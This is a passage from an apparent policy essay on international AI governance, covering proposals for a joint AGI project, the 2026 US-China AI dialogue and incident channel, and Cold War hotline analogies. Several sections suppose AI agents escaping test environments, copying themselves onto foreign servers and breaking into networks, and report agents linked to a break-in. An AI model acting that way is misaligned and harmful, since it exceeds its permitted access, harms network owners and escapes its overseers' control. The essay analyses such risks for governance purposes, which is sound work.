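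More controversially, France and Britain would strengthen their nuclear forces and announce that they might act against anyone, allies included, who built very advanced AI outside a joint framework. These early warnings are meant to shock other countries into cooperating. But they would also add two nuclear powers to an already dangerous standoff, and an American president might not believe a French threat to attack data centres in the United States. The proposal predicts that France will do little until AI is carrying out much of AI research, and leaves open whether the strategy would do more good than harm.

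Europe has taken only modest steps so far. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real joint research centre. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the European CERN plan, hopes that RAISE, an EU scheme for AI in science, could become part of such a centre. Other countries have chosen to work with the United States instead. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined an American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. If the United States can recruit partners one at a time, it has less need to bargain with a coalition.

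### Why would the leader share?

The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it chose Intelsat to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to stop the telephone company AT&T from creating a monopoly that served mainly rich countries. It also needed foreign governments to build ground stations or allow them on their soil. Forethought argues that the United States has more reason to share AI than it had to share satellites, since it depends on allies for chips and researchers, and that AGI would be so valuable that even a small share would satisfy those allies.

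This argument is persuasive about wealth but much less so about power. A satellite network becomes more useful as more countries join it, whereas a decisive advantage is valuable only if other countries don't have it. A government that wanted dominance would lose that advantage by sharing it. The better argument is that a shared project might reduce the risks of racing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that even a group without China might reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to restrain the United States.

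American leaders would first have to take those risks seriously. If they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, an international project would appeal to them mainly as a way to share the cost. They might accept much larger sacrifices if they expect an intelligence explosion. Forethought thinks that expectation would make an international project more likely, but that leaders are more likely to expect something like electricity.

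### Could the founders keep control for themselves?

Intelsat's founders promised from the start to renegotiate, and the United States did give up its majority. Forethought's draft treaty likewise makes the first arrangement temporary, lasting until 2045 or five years after the project built AGI, whichever came sooner. But the United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat partly because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. An American lead in AI might grow, and five years after AGI other countries might be unable to make the United States renegotiate. Settling the permanent rules before the project succeeded would be safer, though it would slow down the first agreement.

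Countries outside the founding group would have even less protection. Forethought concedes that the nine founding countries it proposes are unrepresentative and that this is unjust to most of the world, but doubts that a broader group could agree. Outside countries that kept the rules would receive some of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They could not enforce that promise against a project that had built superintelligence.

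### One project, one point of failure

A single project would also make technical mistakes harder to catch. If its researchers misunderstood how to control their system, there would be no rival laboratory to notice, and secrecy would keep most outside experts from checking. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that several groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would be harder to secure.

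Supporters of a joint project reply that competition is a greater danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model partly supports them, since adding a third team raised the chance of disaster when nobody knew who was ahead. A monopoly also leaves fewer sites to guard. Whether it is safer overall depends on whether the project uses its freedom from competition to slow down. A large bureaucracy answering to several governments might be careful, or it might just work slowly and be late to notice problems.

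Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies sharing control of advanced AI is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country with the same AI, because each member fears the others and will demand checks on them. The argument is weaker for a project in which one member has most of the votes and half the data centres. Leaving AGI to well-regulated private companies would spread power more widely, and Forethought is not confident that an international project would be better.

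### Leaving with what the project has learned

A country might join a joint project, learn how to build the best systems and then leave to build its own. O'Keefe warns that sharing chips and model weights with members could help them do this. Online access to a model is safer because the project can cut it off, but it gives poorer countries less independence. The plans therefore offer members either real control, which they could misuse, or benefits that the leading states could take away.

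Dividing the weights among several countries would make them harder to steal, but researchers could still take their knowledge elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues would forbid former staff to work on similar projects. They also recognise that some safety research would be dangerous if it leaked. A method that let the project match today's models with smaller, more understandable ones might let others make the largest models far more capable. A government that wanted to leave the project would be unlikely to enforce the employment ban on its own scientists. The remaining members would then have to deny it chips, but it might already have enough.

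States could cooperate on safety without taking on most of these problems. Rendall and colleagues think that an international monopoly would face some of the same obstacles as control of atomic energy, but that joint safety research might succeed even if larger plans failed. The state that built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. But the research would not stop that state from dominating the others, and participants would have to withhold findings that also made AI more powerful.

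## The US-China talks of 2026

During 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue about AI and promised to warn each other of serious incidents. They have so far not agreed on a treaty or a joint project, and neither government accepted any limit on what its companies may build.

The two countries had taken a smaller step in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts. The statement of principle covered only nuclear weapons and provided no way to check compliance. Officials from the two countries had also discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but they never announced a second round.

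AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. Specialists quoted in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new channels for consultation would achieve much. The leaders also endorsed "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) compares the two official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and finds that the two sides meant different things by it.

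### New York and Washington

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication, not anything like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue China has most consistently wanted to reopen.

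China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Including AI in the trade talks brings it to senior officials who meet often, but disputes over other subjects could disrupt the dialogue. In July 2024, for example, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.

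Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. He spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took Trump's post to mean that he would keep opposing guardrails. His reason, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), is that slowing AI development would help China catch up.

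At the summit, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and decided to open a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

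### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the plans in more detail in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said they would keep competing. Sharing test methods could help even rivals, because both would benefit from recognising a dangerous model early. But the plans he described would not oblige a company to run the tests or to hold back a model that failed them.

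On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it lists none. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

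Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, since it covers conventional and cyber operations as well as nuclear ones.

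A requirement for human involvement would also be easier to satisfy than one for human control, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. If two officers worked around the clock to split 1,000 AI-proposed targets between them in a day, they would have less than three minutes for each and might approve nearly all of them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. On November 21, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

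### How the official accounts differ

China's accounts of both meetings come from Xinhua, the state news agency. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) covers the Washington summit, and *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) covers the Shenzhen meeting. The American account of the Washington summit is a White House fact sheet. For Shenzhen, the closest American equivalent on military AI is Bessent's interview.

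| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | "Super intelligence", which both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose of the dialogue (September) | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session (September) | By November | In November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans take part in every major operation | Not mentioned |
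| Human control in general (November) | Not mentioned apart from military decisions | AI should always stay under human control |

The September accounts match closely, so both governments have publicly committed to the dialogue and the channel. Their different vocabulary could still cause trouble. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but if the channel covered only "super intelligence incidents" in the researchers' narrower sense, it would go unused until someone built a superintelligence. Chinese officials have not adopted the American term. In Yang and Wang's report, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence, and "super intelligence" appears only in their summary of Trump's remarks.

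The accounts of Shenzhen differ much more than those of Lima. Yang and Wang report that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI risks, but they do not mention military decisions or guardrails. China may have agreed in private and chosen not to publicise it, or Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound more definite than it was. Both governments published the sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024. Until China publishes a similar statement about other military operations, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker evidence of a shared rule than the one from Lima.

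### Did the November round take place?

No report of a separate AI session in November seems to have appeared by early December, and neither government had published a result. On October 8, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. In mid-November, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) summarised Bessent as saying that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue.

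Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised round. By comparison, the Board of Trade, also set up in 2026, held its first meeting by video on November 13, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it within a week. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who considers farm trade much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives officials another chance to report progress.

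### What the agreements leave out

The governments have not said publicly which incidents they would report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. A threshold based on damage would be simple, but it would miss an AI system that had copied itself onto foreign servers and not yet harmed anything, which may be when a warning is most useful. A threshold based on loss of control would cover this case, but it would depend on companies admitting the loss.

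EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements also do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A diplomat on night duty could pass on a message but probably couldn't judge whether a description of a rogue AI agent made technical sense.

The agreements also contain no limit on training, no duty to pause and no inspections. If one country concealed an incident, the other would have to discover it through its own intelligence gathering. The agreements don't include the advance notice of large training runs or the yearly exchange of information that MIRI would pair with such a channel.

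Keeping chip controls out of the talks made an agreement easier to reach, because the two sides could discuss accidents without first settling their main dispute. But it also leaves Washington with little to offer if it later wants China to make a larger commitment than providing a telephone number. China has less reason to help an American-led safety effort while the United States is trying to hold back China's AI industry.

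### What a hotline can do

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teletype link that opened in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis a year earlier, American officials had needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Operators tested the new link every hour. It carried typed messages in each sender's own language because a hurried conversation through interpreters could easily have gone wrong.

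The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to investigate. The Soviets could see the aircraft but not their purpose. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why, and events soon confirmed this innocent explanation.

The hotline could not ensure that either side told the truth. When President Jimmy Carter used it in 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, which Carter considered a lie. A hotline helps when both governments want to avoid a war and one of them lacks information, but it does very little when their goals conflict.

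The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went further by changing how the American and Soviet navies behaved. Their warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. Under the agreement, crews could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. They had to signal their intentions and keep clear of each other's formations. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons, yet dangerous encounters became less frequent. The annual meetings continued even after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

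An AI version would need similarly concrete rules. For example, each government could require its developers to report any agent's escape from its test environment within hours, and to keep agents that practise hacking off the open internet. Experts from both countries could review the year's incidents together. The naval agreement had the advantage that each captain could see what the other ship was doing, whereas a government usually can't see what a foreign AI company's agents have done unless the agents attack something that government owns.

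China has not always answered US calls during crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts for hours. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Some Chinese strategists have argued that crisis hotlines encourage American forces to take more risks near China. This concern applies less to an AI accident, because neither government would have intended it, although a government may not know at first that it was an accident.

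### Reporting a runaway AI system

If agents from an American company escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company's network, the American company would have to notice the escape, trace the break-in to its agents and tell the US government before Washington could warn Beijing. After Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI took four days to connect it to its own agents. US officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, while company lawyers worried about liability and intelligence officers worried about revealing what the agents could do.

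When the message arrives, officials in Beijing have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had attacked the network on purpose might also blame a runaway AI. Suppose they initially put the chance that the attack was deliberate at 30%. How much a message changes that estimate depends on how much more likely it is to be sent after an accident than after a deliberate attack. The figures below are illustrative.

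| Message from Washington | Chance of sending it after an accident | Chance of sending it after a deliberate attack | Chance the attack was deliberate, given the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We did not do this" | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| "An AI agent escaped from one of our companies" | 60% | 20% | 12.5% |
| The same, with details that let the victim stop the attack | 40% | 2% | 2% |

A denial alone is not evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would deny it too. The detailed message is convincing because an attacker would ruin its own operation by sending it. It might include the network addresses the agents were using, the passwords they had stolen and a way to lock them out. Washington would be reluctant to send these details, since they could reveal American hacking methods or weaknesses in the company's security.

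Once a channel exists, the absence of a message is also evidence. If companies caught and reported 80% of accidents within a day, and an attacker sent a false warning 20% of the time, a day without a message would raise the estimated probability of a deliberate attack from 30% to 63%. If companies caught only 10% of accidents that quickly, the probability would be about 28%. Governments therefore need to know how slowly their rival's companies detect accidents, or they may mistake slow detection for evidence of an attack.

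Washington might send a more alarming message, asking Beijing to shut down Chinese data centres because an AI system had copied itself into them. Chinese officials would have to consider whether the request was a trick to disable Chinese computing. They could check more easily if the two countries had agreed beforehand what evidence to send and had trained staff to examine it, for example by comparing files on a few suspect servers with a sample from Washington. An inexpensive exercise with an invented incident would show both governments where the procedure failed.

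Under MAIM, a warning could also be dangerous for the sender. A government that admitted losing control of a very capable system would reveal how advanced its AI research was, and its rivals might treat this as a reason for sabotage. Governments would be more likely to report honestly if their rivals promised not to use a warning as grounds for attacking a project, but that promise would be hard to keep if the warning suggested that another, worse failure was coming.

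### China's proposals and its view of American motives

China has asked for broader cooperation than the United States wants. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with a possible headquarters in Shanghai. It would coordinate rules and technical standards and help developing countries use AI. China presents it as open to all countries, in contrast to US-led coalitions. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a July 2026 conference in Shanghai.

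In November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" and described AI as the common wealth of humanity, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The Foreign Ministry has described even the dialogue with the United States partly in terms of shared benefit. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun presents the dialogue as a way to promote AI that does good and benefits people around the world, according to 直新闻's *中美元首会晤后首场蓝厅记者会 记者们都在问什么？* (2026).

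These proposals would give poorer countries more say than the US-led coalitions do. They would also suit China, which could sell its models and chips to partner countries and gain support against export controls. The proposals do not include a compute cap or inspections of frontier projects, so a cooperation body of this kind could spread AI's benefits without preventing any state from seeking a decisive advantage. Xi's call to keep AI under human control does not commit China to stop AI development at any particular point.

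According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators think Washington wanted the AI summit because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after the 28 partnerships. They also expect the United States to tighten its controls further, which they believe will push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Their explanation for the summit fits the timing poorly, because the two leaders were already dealing with AI in May, two months before China announced the partnerships. The United States did tighten its controls again in November, as the commentators expected.

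Bessent has given these commentators some support. In the interview after Shenzhen, he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted warnings about Chinese accidents but no restraint on its own progress. The channel may still be sincere, because a country that intends to stay ahead also has reason to prevent a war over a misunderstanding.

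### Would China keep an agreement?

American hawks suspect China of similar motives. Dodge and Hochberg argued in July 2026 that Beijing would cheat on an AI agreement and use arms control negotiations to gain an advantage by slowing American companies down. On this view, the United States would restrain itself because its courts, journalists and employees would expose violations, while China could break the rules in secret.

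China's record on an earlier promise about hacking gives the objection some weight. In 2015, Xi assured President Barack Obama that China would not use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw a large fall in Chinese intrusions, although it had started before the promise. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its word. The agreement may have reduced hacking for a few years, but it did not last, and nobody could inspect the hackers' computers to check compliance.

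How much this matters depends on what China would promise. If it secretly broke a compute cap, it might gain a lead the United States could never recover from, but if it failed to report an accident, the United States would be about as badly informed as before the channel existed. The main danger would be that American officials came to rely on warnings that did not arrive. They can avoid this by continuing to spy and by treating silence as weak evidence of safety. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is therefore much stronger against a halt than against the arrangements of 2026.

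The case for talking also doesn't depend on trust. The Soviet Union observed the Incidents at Sea agreement even while it was secretly building biological weapons, because collisions endangered its own sailors too. China has a comparable interest in hearing quickly about an American AI system that has escaped. Regular meetings would let each government learn which of the other's officials understand the technology and how long the other's companies take to report a problem. Either government would need this knowledge to design a stricter agreement.

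Modest talks risk taking the place of stronger measures, since leaders can point to them whenever critics ask what they are doing about AI. The hawks' worry about concessions is less pressing for now, because the United States has given up neither chips nor research. The United States may also be the first side to have its honesty tested. American companies build most of the frontier systems, so the next serious escape could well start there, and American officials would then have to decide how much to tell Beijing.
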